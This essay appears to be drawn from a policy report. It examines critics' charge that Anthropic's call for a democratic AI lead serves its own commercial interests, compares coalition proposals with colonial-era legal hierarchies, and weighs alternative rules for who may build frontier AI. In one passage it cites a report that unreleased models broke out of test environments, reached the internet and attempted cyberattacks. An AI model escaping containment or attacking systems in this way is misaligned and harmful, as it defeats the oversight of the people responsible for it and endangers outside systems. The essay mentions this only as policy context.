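The strongest version of the charge is that every part of the strategy benefits the people who wrote it. If democracies must lead, American companies must lead, because no other democracy has comparable ones. Chip controls deprive those companies' cheapest competitors of computing power. And as long as voters believe in a race with China, any law that slows an American company seems to help China.

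Anthropic has sometimes made it easy to call the case for democratic leadership self-serving. In written testimony to the Senate, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, its head of national security wrote of "ensuring that U.S. frontier AI model developers remain dominant", a group that includes Anthropic (Chhabra, 2025).

Nathan Robinson is the bluntest critic. In *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, his Current Affairs reply to Amodei's January 2026 essay, he writes that an arms race would be "very profitable" for Amodei's company. He also argues that autocracy describes how a country treats its own people, so anyone worried about foreign threats should ask which countries are aggressive. By that standard he considers the United States far worse than China, and he suspects Amodei talks about democracies and autocracies to avoid the comparison. Robinson makes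 his case easier by leaving out Chinese pressure on Taiwan, but he is right that how a country treats its own people and how aggressive it is abroad are different questions.

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark leaves open whether the call to scale quickly is motivated by a wish to avoid regulation. He remarks only that industries from big tobacco to big oil have found creative arguments against regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recounts how cigarette executives decided in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because AI companies do nearly the reverse and publicise the future dangers of their products, which Kayser-Bril also regards as a strategy. Tobacco is a better comparison for companies' assurances that they will learn to control AI in time, and Tegmark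 wants outsiders to scrutinise those assurances.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but calls the September pacing plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and expects the company to revise them when they get in its way. For example, Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so new rules would cost his rivals more. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators working inside each company. If they earn industry salaries, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. If they earn a fifth as much, they will end up applying for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed. Amodei's November proposal to legally require evaluators addresses part of this criticism, but not how they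 would be paid.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or bending public rules to suit a private company. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports his argument that Anthropic wants restrictions that would suppress cheaper open-source models. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei vehemently denied this. Huang also has an interest, since chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales.

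China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof of American hegemony, while Chinese writers outside government have paid more attention to Anthropic's commercial motives. Huxiu's *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意？* (2026) reports critics' view that Anthropic uses "safety" as cover for squeezing out competitors. The Fudan researchers note that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026, called for a conditional global pause on 4 June, and released two new frontier models on 9 June. They add that in 2023, when his company was worth far less, Amodei did not sign the letter calling for a pause. The timing is suggestive, but Anthropic publishes warnings so often that one was likely to appear near any important date.

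These critics disagree about what Anthropic wants. Sacks thinks it wants too much regulation, while others suspect that it talks about a race in order to get less. Both could be right if Anthropic favours only rules that hurt its rivals. But a critic who would treat support for a law and opposition to it as equal evidence of greed is no longer testing whether Anthropic is greedy.

A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress is better evidence. It would have replaced much state AI law with federal rules. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unpersuaded, arguing that a company shows what it would settle for when it circulates a bill.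 Six weeks later, Amodei wrote in an essay that federal law should mainly be a floor, that states should be free to go further, and that obeying the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agreed. Amodei's proposals would require more of Anthropic than the draft bill, and the company's future lobbying will show which position it holds.

### When a motive counts as evidence

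A motive cannot refute an argument, but it matters when the argument rests on trust. Suppose a locksmith tells you that your front door is easy to break into. Her interest in selling locks doesn't matter if she opens the door with a hairpin while you watch, but it matters a good deal if she tells you that only a professional could see the weakness, because you then have only her word.

Anyone can check much of the case for a democratic lead, including chip production, benchmark scores and the record of repression in Xinjiang. Some of its supporters, such as the historian Philip Zelikow, do not run AI companies. Tegmark similarly argues that investors might suspect a chief executive who warns of losing control of AI of hype, but that academics gain little from such hype and some whistleblowers risk their own stock options.

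Outsiders can't easily check other claims, such as how capable a company's unreleased models are or how much time its safety work needs. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Only people inside the company would know whether the evidence justified that belief, and they would lose a great deal of money by admitting it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much to discount a claim made by someone who profits from it. Suppose the claim is as likely to be true as false. An impartial expert would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from the expert raises the chance that it is true from 50% to 90%. Someone who profits from the claim might make it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from them raises the chance only to 60%. A motive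 can make someone's word worthless as evidence, but it does not make the claim more likely to be false. The speaker can regain some trust by doing things that a person who cared only about profit would avoid.

### Does the position cost its holder anything?

The revenue Anthropic may lose by refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies is the most relevant cost, because the refusal follows directly from the belief that democracies should lead. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described Anthropic as the first American AI company to limit its sales this way, so no competitor had forced it to do so. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible loss in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

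Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2025 work out to about $1.4 billion, so if the ban cost $300 million a year, that was around 5% of its annualized revenue. A year later, with quarterly sales of roughly $17 billion, the same sum would be less than 0.5%. But the excluded customers would probably have bought more by then. If their spending had grown as fast as everyone else's, the ban would now cost more than $3.5 billion a year.

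The ban also protects Anthropic's business. One reason Anthropic gave in its announcement was that Chinese-owned firms could copy its models through distillation and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from America and its allies. Anthropic is one of those companies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that Amodei had pressed for technological sanctions on China, particularly after DeepSeek's success. A company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice, so the ban is only moderate evidence of sincerity. Support for chip controls is weaker evidence, since Anthropic buys chips and does not sell them.

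Amodei defends Anthropic's wider record. He wrote in September that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit", and in October he answered nine complaints from Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Encode. They included $500 billion in computing deals and a new safety policy that dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, among them strict filters against biological weapons, support for California's AI safety law and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these were large sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

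The latest example is Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company postponed this stage for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

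The AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it kept doing this while AI progress was at its fastest, full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks, according to the model.

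Those figures measure how much time the world gains from a delay, but not how much money Anthropic loses. If the new model would raise sales by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost Anthropic about $800 million, based on its third-quarter sales of about $1.3 billion a week. The delay could therefore be expensive for the company while doing little for safety.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. The rise fits the Fudan researchers' view that a reputation for safety adds to the company's value, but many things move a newly listed share, so it doesn't show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing.

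The delay is still some evidence that race talk is not just an excuse never to slow down. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but leave other pacing measures until the whole industry joined in. A month later, Anthropic went a little further than that on its own.

### Does Anthropic keep to it when it hurts?

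In a July 2025 message obtained by WIRED, Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he accepted that the money would "enrich dictators" and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought it would be hard to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success".

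Amodei estimated that the region had at least $100 billion to invest, and he expected Anthropic to find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion funding round that Anthropic announced in September 2025, the same week it cut off Chinese-owned customers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead a $30 billion round the following February.

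Amodei argued in his defence that taking money differs from giving up control. He continued to oppose large training clusters in the Gulf, where the host government would have power over the chips. His 2024 essay had called for democracies to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, and a Qatari shareholder does not set those terms. Anthropic's structure supports this defence. Tsai quotes a report that the seven co-founders will keep 50.1% of shareholder votes and that a separate trust will appoint most of the board, which would prevent Gulf funds from taking over the company by buying shares.

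Investors can have influence without votes, though. A company that hopes to raise more money next year has a reason not to offend potential investors, a risk Amodei acknowledged. He also argued that Anthropic could not easily refuse Gulf money while its competitors took it. Companies justify joining the AI race in the same way, saying they regret the race but are taking part because others are. A company could use this excuse to abandon almost any principle that put it at a disadvantage, including pacing.

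Within a few months in 2025, Anthropic decided to seek billions of dollars from funds controlled by two authoritarian governments and gave up hundreds of millions from companies under a third, China's. It opposed a Chinese lead in AI even when that cost it money, but did not follow a general rule against strengthening autocrats.

### Would supporters accept the rule from another leader?

Suppose Chinese labs were a year ahead and Beijing offered Americans cheap AI services if American companies stopped training frontier models. Few supporters of a democratic lead would accept, and they could say without contradiction that China's form of government makes the difference.

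A fairer test is whether Anthropic would stop training its own models, in return for a share of the benefits, if a company in another democracy, such as France's Mistral, had the best ones. Someone who cared only about democratic leadership ought to consider it. No company has faced that choice, but Chhabra told senators that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first, and offered recommendations to extend "American dominance in AI". This is an argument for one democracy's lead, though an American witness would naturally appeal to American interests in the Senate. Amodei's June 2026 essay makes a better case, because the safeguards it proposes would bind every member of the coalition, including the United States.

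That same month, the American government used export controls against Anthropic's own models. Anthropic obeyed, but objected that other models had the same ability that worried the government. A Chinese company could make a similar objection to chip controls. The technology writer Masnick noticed a plainer double standard among venture capitalists, who had warned that President Biden would shut down powerful models but seemed relaxed when President Trump did it.

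OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has questioned whether Anthropic accepts democratic authority at home. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, he said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms (Fortune, 2026). But Anthropic turned down contract terms and went to court, which democracies allow companies to do. Altman's argument also suited OpenAI, which signed an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

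The Fudan University researchers raise a harder problem by pointing out that Anthropic's limits on military use forbid mass surveillance of Americans, but not of anyone else. They also cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency use Anthropic's Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. Anthropic could answer that every major power spies abroad and that governments owe special protection to their own citizens. But China could make the same argument, and few Americans would accept it as a reason for China to put them under mass surveillance.

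## Does the strategy repeat colonial patterns?

In the nineteenth century, European governments applied one set of legal rules to each other and another to most of Asia and Africa. They justified this by saying that only "civilised" states had earned full rights. Some critics think democracies would do much the same if they kept the most powerful AI for themselves and offered everyone else the benefits. Colonialism also involved conquest, forced labour and open racism, which no AI proposal contains. The comparison is therefore most useful for examining the legal arrangements that powerful states set up and the reasons they gave for them.

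### The standard of civilisation

The historian Gerrit Gong reconstructed the European entry test in a 1984 book. Prott (1987), in *The Standard of 'Civilization'*, a review of the book, lists five things a "civilised" state had to do:

- protect basic rights, especially the lives, property and trade of foreigners
- run an organised government that could defend the country
- obey international law, including the laws of war, and keep proper courts and published laws
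- maintain permanent diplomatic relations
- follow the accepted customs of civilised society, which ruled out slavery, polygamy and the burning of widows.

Gong thought the reasoning was circular. The norms were European, and a country that did not share them counted as uncivilised for that reason.

Countries that failed had to accept what historians call unequal treaties. Britain got China to sign the Treaty of Nanking in 1842 by threatening to bombard the city. Under treaties of this kind, a foreigner accused of a crime faced a court run by his own consul, and the host country could not raise its tariffs above a low fixed rate. A "most-favoured-nation" clause gave each Western power any privilege another obtained, and the host country got no such right in return.

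Lai (2014), in *Sovereignty and "Civilization"*, went through the lawyers' own books and found that they never agreed on a standard, although Gong's list makes the test look as if its requirements were fixed and known in advance. The English jurist Thomas Lawrence thought no general rule was possible and left the decision to whichever powers were dealing with the country concerned. In 1883 the Scottish jurist James Lorimer divided humanity into civilised, barbarous and savage zones, with full legal recognition only for the civilised one.

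The founding members did not have to pass the test. Lorimer put all the states of South America in his civilised zone, although Brazil did not abolish slavery until 1888.

### How Japan got in

Japan signed its main unequal treaty with the United States in 1858. In 1871 it sent a mission abroad to ask for better terms. The Americans were sympathetic, but the European powers replied that they would automatically get any new advantage Japan gave the Americans and keep all their old privileges. In Berlin, Bismarck told the mission that great powers obeyed international law when it suited them.

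Japan then did what the test seemed to require by adopting a constitution modelled on Prussia's and having foreign experts help write its new legal codes. Its leading public intellectual, Fukuzawa Yukichi, treated Western civilisation as a means of staying independent. Shahabuddin (2019), in *The 'standard of civilization' in international law*, quotes Fukuzawa's view that a few cannons were worth more than a hundred volumes of international law.

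On 16 July 1894 Britain agreed to give up its consular courts in Japan after five years. About two weeks later Japan declared war on China, and won easily. Legal advisers to the Japanese army and navy published books in French and English to show that Japan had obeyed the laws of war. Thomas Holland, an Oxford professor of international law, described how Japanese troops at Port Arthur killed non-combatants, including women and children, over four days. He called the troops' behaviour detestable. The other Western powers still signed new treaties with Japan.

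Historians disagree about what persuaded the powers to renegotiate their treaties with Japan. Shahabuddin argues in *The 'Standard of Civilization' in international law* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2018), a summary of his research, that they agreed only after Japan had won an imperial war. The British treaty came before the war, so legal reform must have had some effect. But Lai thinks a defeat could have undone the treaty. The Japanese writer Okakura Kakuzo remarked in 1906 that the West "calls her civilized since she began to commit wholesale slaughter on Manchurian battlefields".

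Passing the test did not make Japan fully equal, either. In 1919 it asked for a clause on racial equality in the League of Nations' founding treaty. Most of the delegates who voted were in favour, but President Wilson, as chair, ruled that the clause had failed. China did not get rid of foreign consular courts until 1943.

Applicants to a democratic coalition learn from how its members apply the test. If outsiders come to believe that the coalition respects strength more than good conduct, they will invest in their own frontier AI before they reform their surveillance laws, which would intensify the race the coalition wants to win.

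### Mill's exemption for "barbarians"

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave a well-known defence of separate rules in his 1859 essay on non-intervention. He had recently retired from the East India Company, which governed much of India, after 35 years. (In his June 2026 essay, Amodei names the same company as an example of a business that took on the powers of a state, and worries that AI companies could do likewise.)

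In *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, an extract from the essay, Mill argued that civilised nations need not treat "barbarians" as they treated each other. He thought barbarians could not keep to rules and so would never reciprocate. He also thought conquest by foreigners would probably do them good. In his view, they had "no rights as a nation", except a right to treatment that would prepare them to become one as soon as possible.

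Supporters of a democratic lead also doubt that autocracies will keep agreements. But they can cite what particular governments have done, and inspectors could check whether those governments comply. Mill's claim was about the minds of whole peoples, so no treaty record could have disproved it.

Amodei's 2024 plan is closer to the other half of Mill's argument, because it would promote democracy in countries whose governments do not want it, for the good of their people. Mill opposed this between civilised nations. He argues in the same essay that foreigners should generally not free a people from its own rulers, because people who have not won their freedom themselves seldom keep it. He could have approved of the plan on his own principles only by classing China as barbarous.

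### The League of Nations mandates

After the First World War, the victors put Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab lands under "mandates", in which a state governed a territory on behalf of the League of Nations. *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations* called the well-being of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" a "sacred trust of civilization" and stated that "advanced nations" should act as their tutors.

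The League sorted the territories into three classes by their supposed stage of development. Class A covered former Ottoman lands such as Iraq and Syria, which the League provisionally recognised as independent nations in need of advice. Class B covered most of Germany's African colonies, which the ruling states administered directly under conditions such as a ban on the slave trade. Class C covered South West Africa and several Pacific islands, which the ruling states could run as part of their own territory. The University of Nottingham's *Mandates* calls the system the League's most explicit intervention in racial affairs, though the system's ultimate aim was self-government.

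The mandates improved on annexation because the ruling states had to report every year to a commission in Geneva. But the commission could not visit the territories, and petitions from the inhabitants had to pass through the government they were complaining about. Article 22 promised that the wishes of the Class A peoples would be "a principal consideration" in choosing who ruled them. An American commission found in 1919 that most Syrians it heard from opposed French rule, but France still got the mandate.

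Article 22 also gave no date for independence. Iraq became formally independent in 1932, but South Africa held South West Africa, now Namibia, until 1990 and extended apartheid to it. Ethiopia and Liberia took South Africa to the International Court of Justice, which dismissed their case in 1966. The court held that the sacred trust was a moral ideal and that the two countries had no legal right to enforce it.

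### Checking the AI proposals

The standard of civilisation and the mandates had four features in common. Insiders wrote the test, and they also judged who had passed. Outsiders received benefits at the insiders' discretion and could not enforce them. Nobody set a date by which outsiders would become equals. The table compares the AI proposals on each point.

| Arrangement | Who writes the test | Who judges | What outsiders receive | When they become equals |
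|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of civilisation | European powers | The same powers, case by case | Trade on unequal terms | No date |
| League mandates | The victors of 1918 | The League's Council, where several ruling states sat | Government "for their well-being" | No date |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | United States and close allies | The same states | Peaceful benefits, if they give up superintelligence | No date, and perhaps never as builders |
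| O'Keefe, July 2024 | United States and allies at first | Inspectors, other members and intelligence services | Benefits that members commit themselves to share | When they join and keep the rules |
| Amodei, October 2024 | The democratic coalition | The coalition | A growing share, in return for support | No date |
| Amodei, June 2026 | The democratic coalition | Not stated | Chips for members, and possible help for developing countries | When they meet the standards, with no timetable |

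Aschenbrenner's plan has all four features. It is also more closed than the standard of civilisation was, because states outside the inner group have no test they could pass to become builders. O'Keefe's proposal resembles the colonial pattern least, because its members would have a duty to share, although the United States and its allies would still write the first draft of the rules.

Amodei's later plan improves on his earlier one because its safeguards are more specific than the old standard of "civilisation". But he also wants members to build AI "according to their common values", which is vague enough to let existing members admit a friend or refuse a rival. The founders would also start sharing chips without first having to pass the membership test themselves, much as Brazil did not have to give up slavery to count as "civilised".

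Governments have so far offered less than these plans propose. The Diffusion Rule gave countries in its middle tier no way to move up. When the US government cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, even close allies had nowhere to appeal, which meant that they too had access to American AI only as a favour.

### Developing countries as recipients

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026), a former senior UN official, made a similar criticism of Amodei's June 2026 essay within days of its publication. Ryan welcomes Amodei's call for governments to be able to block dangerous models, but he points out that the developing world appears in the essay only once, as a recipient of benefits that a coalition might choose to hand out. The essay's one sentence on the subject is that coordination "could help bring the benefits of AI to developing countries".

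Ryan's main argument is practical. An engineered disease or an AI system that nobody can control would not stop at the coalition's borders. Poor countries with few spare hospital beds and weak cyberdefences could suffer most. To manage such risks, inspectors need access to places the coalition does not trust, and governments have to accept rules they did not write. He thinks a closed coalition will struggle to secure either. He adds that a coalition that claims authority from democracy weakens that claim when it designs rules to exclude people.

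Ryan proposes a UN process on verifying compliance, to start before the next big jump in AI capability, and wants the most exposed countries to have a central role in setting test standards. A body broader than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. The obvious objection is that the talks could take too long. Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention lasted about a decade before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ryan takes this as a reason to begin early, but AI companies now release stronger models every few months, so somebody would need to set interim rules.

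The Non-Proliferation Treaty, his preferred precedent, is also less equal than he suggests. He praises it for including rivals as well as friends, but the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it, and it set no deadline for the nuclear powers to give up their weapons. India's Jaswant Singh called the result "nuclear apartheid" in 1998.

Other writers worry more about dependence on foreign AI than about exclusion from it. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argued in 2020 that Western AI is often poorly suited to African problems, holds back local products and leaves the continent reliant on foreign software. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) connects this work with Luke Munn's research on digital labour, which compares the AI industry's use of poorly paid workers with colonial extraction. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan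 workers earned less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI.

This criticism also applies to Chinese companies. Chatham House, a British think tank, warns that American and Chinese AI are both foreign technology to many countries, and that either could become a form of "digital colonialism". A democratic lead would change which country they depended on, but it would not create or end their dependence.

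They could also depend on others to set the rules. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, calls this "governance dependency". It reports that only one African country takes part in the international network of AI safety institutes, and that the continent accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models. Once governments and companies have settled on standards and built data centres to match, latecomers will find those standards hard to change.

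How people interpret the proposal also matters. Daily Maverick (2024), a South African news site, summarised Amodei's first essay as a plan to make "the West stronger and scarier than its enemies". South Africa is a constitutional democracy and could in principle join the coalition, but the site took "democracies" to mean "the West".

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference by far between the strategy and colonialism is that no AI proposal would have one country govern another. France governed Syria under a mandate, and shelled Damascus in 1925 to put down a revolt. Under Amodei's plan, a country that stayed out would keep its own government, courts and taxes, and could buy AI from China. Critics who call the strategy "colonial" without saying what they mean tend to obscure this difference.

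Amodei also says that members would keep full authority over their own affairs. He asks for nothing like the unequal treaties, which took away a country's control of its tariffs and of trials on its own soil. American export controls faintly resemble those treaties because they cover goods made with American technology, and so bind some foreign companies in their own countries. But the companies most affected are in rich allied states such as the Netherlands.

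The reply that any country may join is less convincing, because the standard of civilisation was also open to newcomers, and Japan got in. Openness means little unless applicants know what they have to do and can trust whoever decides.

Former colonies could be founders of the coalition, and some would have to be, because the chip supply chain depends on South Korea and Taiwan, which were both Japanese colonies until 1945. India has already joined Pax Silica, Washington's AI supply-chain group. The coalition would not have a colour bar. But states that have suffered from an unfair test do not always object to it once they are admitted. Japan took Taiwan in the same war that helped it win recognition as civilised, and Fukuzawa advised his government to deal with China and Korea "exactly as the Westerners do".

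Democracy is also a better test than civilisation, because it concerns how a government treats its own people rather than whether they live like Europeans. In surveys across 39 African countries between 2021 and 2023, the research network Afrobarometer found that about two-thirds of people preferred democracy to any other kind of government, though they may still object to Washington deciding which countries are democratic.

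Finally, the main target is China, which has nuclear weapons and the world's second-largest economy. Keeping technology from such a rival is ordinary great-power politics, whereas the mandates were imposed on peoples who could not resist. China also has a history of ranking other nations. Shahabuddin describes how its emperors expected tribute from their neighbours and regarded people beyond their influence as barbarians. But rules written for China can also restrict weaker countries. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* makes this point about American chip controls, and most of the countries in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier were no threat to anyone.

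### What a redesign could change

A coalition could remove much of its resemblance to colonial patterns. It could invite countries such as Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia to help write the standards before they joined. An independent panel would take the judging away from insiders, provided it started testing founders and applicants on the same day. Shares or votes would make the benefits an entitlement rather than a favour.

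It is also possible to set a date for equality. In 1949 the UN General Assembly put the former colony of Italian Somaliland under Italian administration for ten years, to be followed by independence. Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines sat on a council in Mogadishu that advised the Italians. This was still foreign rule, and by the former coloniser, but Somalia became independent on schedule in 1960. An AI coalition could likewise promise to decide on each application within a year, and to give up its special privileges on a fixed date unless outsiders agreed to renew them.

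Other features belong to any exclusive coalition. Its founders will have more influence than later members, and it has to withhold something from outsiders to give them a reason to join. Most importantly, a coalition that intends to stay ahead permanently cannot say when it will let others catch up. This is less of a problem for Amodei's pacing plan than for his 2024 plan. A lead meant to allow time for safety work can end when that work is done, but outsiders can never become equals if the goal is lasting military superiority.

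Countries outside the entente can also improve their position without waiting to be invited in. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), whose contributors include a former chief scientific adviser to India's government, argues that a group of "bridge powers" could build frontier models together. Schoemaker's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026) criticizes the United States and China for offering poorer countries a choice of patron, and recommends that these countries pool their money and computing power by region.

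In 2025 an alliance of African governments announced a $60 billion fund and then, in November, set up an Africa AI Council, so that they could bargain as one market instead of more than fifty. Schoemaker admits that very little of the money has been paid out. Without it, most of these governments will still have to negotiate for computing power separately.

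## What other rule could decide who builds frontier AI?

Poorer countries can bargain together for better access to AI, but that doesn't settle who may build the strongest models. The table compares the democracies-first strategy with four other rules.

| Rule | Who may build | Who checks | What China would gain | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies first | Coalition members | The members, or outside raters | Little, until it accepts the coalition's terms | China races on, or the coalition abuses its lead |
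| Conduct test | Any state that meets the standards | International inspectors | A way to qualify without holding elections | A state passes and later expels the inspectors |
| US-China agreement first | The two powers, within limits | Each other | Equal standing, and perhaps chips | Both race again with less trust |
| Open middle-power project | A joint organisation | Every member | A vote | One more contender in the race |
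| Common ceiling | Nobody above the ceiling | Inspectors who count chips | No American breakthrough to fear | A cheat gets ahead in secret |

### A conduct test

Aviation already has a test that judges countries by their conduct. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates countries on whether their regulators meet standards set by a UN agency. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico, a democracy, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the country passed again in 2023. The United Arab Emirates, an autocracy, kept the top rating during that time.

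Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation certify states' AI regulation, and that certified states refuse some trade with uncertified ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could buy the best chips only if it accepted oversight of large training runs.

A short version of the rule might let a state host the training of frontier models if:

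- it declares every large cluster of AI chips and lets inspectors count the chips and check the biggest training runs
- its labs pass outside tests for dangerous abilities at agreed points, and a regulator can stop a run
- its labs protect model weights well enough to resist theft by a foreign intelligence service
- it reports serious incidents within days
- it does not use AI for mass surveillance of its own people, and anyone who suspects that it does can go to an independent court.

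The United States passes most tests of regime type, but it would probably fail this test. No federal law lets a regulator stop a training run, and agencies can still buy Americans' data in bulk. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) also recounts that in 2026 unreleased models inside frontier AI companies broke out of their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. None of this would matter under a rule based on elections. Singapore, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, could probably meet the first four conditions without changing how it holds elections.

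China could also meet those four conditions, but it could not meet the fifth without independent courts. Keeping the fifth condition would therefore exclude China, much as Amodei's standards would, and would not help bring Chinese labs under inspection. Without it, inspectors could certify a government that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove.

One solution is to use the first four conditions to decide who may build frontier AI, and the fifth to decide who may buy the coalition's chips. China could then train frontier models on its own chips under inspection, while the coalition refused to supply chips to China's security services. But China would have less reason to let inspectors in, because it would get no chips in return.

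A state can also meet the conditions and later abandon them. North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Expelling inspectors at least warns other states, but with AI the warning might come only months before the danger.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have begun to talk about AI, so far mainly about warnings rather than limits. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". President Trump prefers that name for all AI, so the dialogue is not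 specifically about machines that surpass people. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

Neither statement on AI limits training, chips or model releases, and neither provides for inspections. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A hotline also works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

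In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Read literally, that would let AI choose the targets once a person had started the operation. The agreement is broader than a similar promise President Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons in 2024, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the new promise would work.

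Bessent said before the meeting that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This plan has drawn less notice but may prove more useful, because inspectors could not enforce a common safety standard without tests that both governments trust.

### What would bring China to accept limits?

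Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that China should want limits on AI now because it is behind. He compares the American lead to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union was not ready to discuss arms limits until it had caught up. Ferguson thinks China cannot safely wait that long, because American AI could disable its defences in the meantime. He fears that China will act first if it gets no reassurance, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring Washington to resist. That would put the island's chip factories at risk without an invasion.

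His remedy is an arms control agreement in which the two powers would use their duopoly to stop models as strong as Anthropic's Mythos from spreading. American companies would also agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. This would divide countries by who developed the technology first, as the nuclear treaty did, so China would be among those allowed to build frontier AI, while France and Japan would be excluded.

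Some people in Beijing draw a different lesson from the Cold War. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026), an American columnist recalls telling a Chinese counterpart how Washington and Moscow had built up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Salib and Goldstein also start from China's fear of losing. They argue that China will never sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Their first claim rules out some deals that look fair, such as an equal slowdown. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If both countries halved their speed, that lag would double to 14 months. If both instead agreed to stop at America's current level, China would catch up in seven months.

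An example with invented numbers shows why the threat matters too. Suppose these are the values that China puts on four outcomes:

| Outcome | Value to China |
|---|---|
| Racing on under today's restrictions | 55 |
| A common ceiling that lets China draw level | 50 |
| Racing on while the United States throttles it | 35 |
| A deal that keeps China second for good | 30 |

A threat makes China accept the common ceiling instead of racing, but it still refuses permanent second place. The threat has to be conditional. If Washington would keep restricting China after a deal, the ceiling might be worth only 30 to China, and it would race anyway. This is a problem for Amodei's plan, which keeps chip controls in place while seeking coordination, because China has no reason to sign if the restrictions stay whatever it does.

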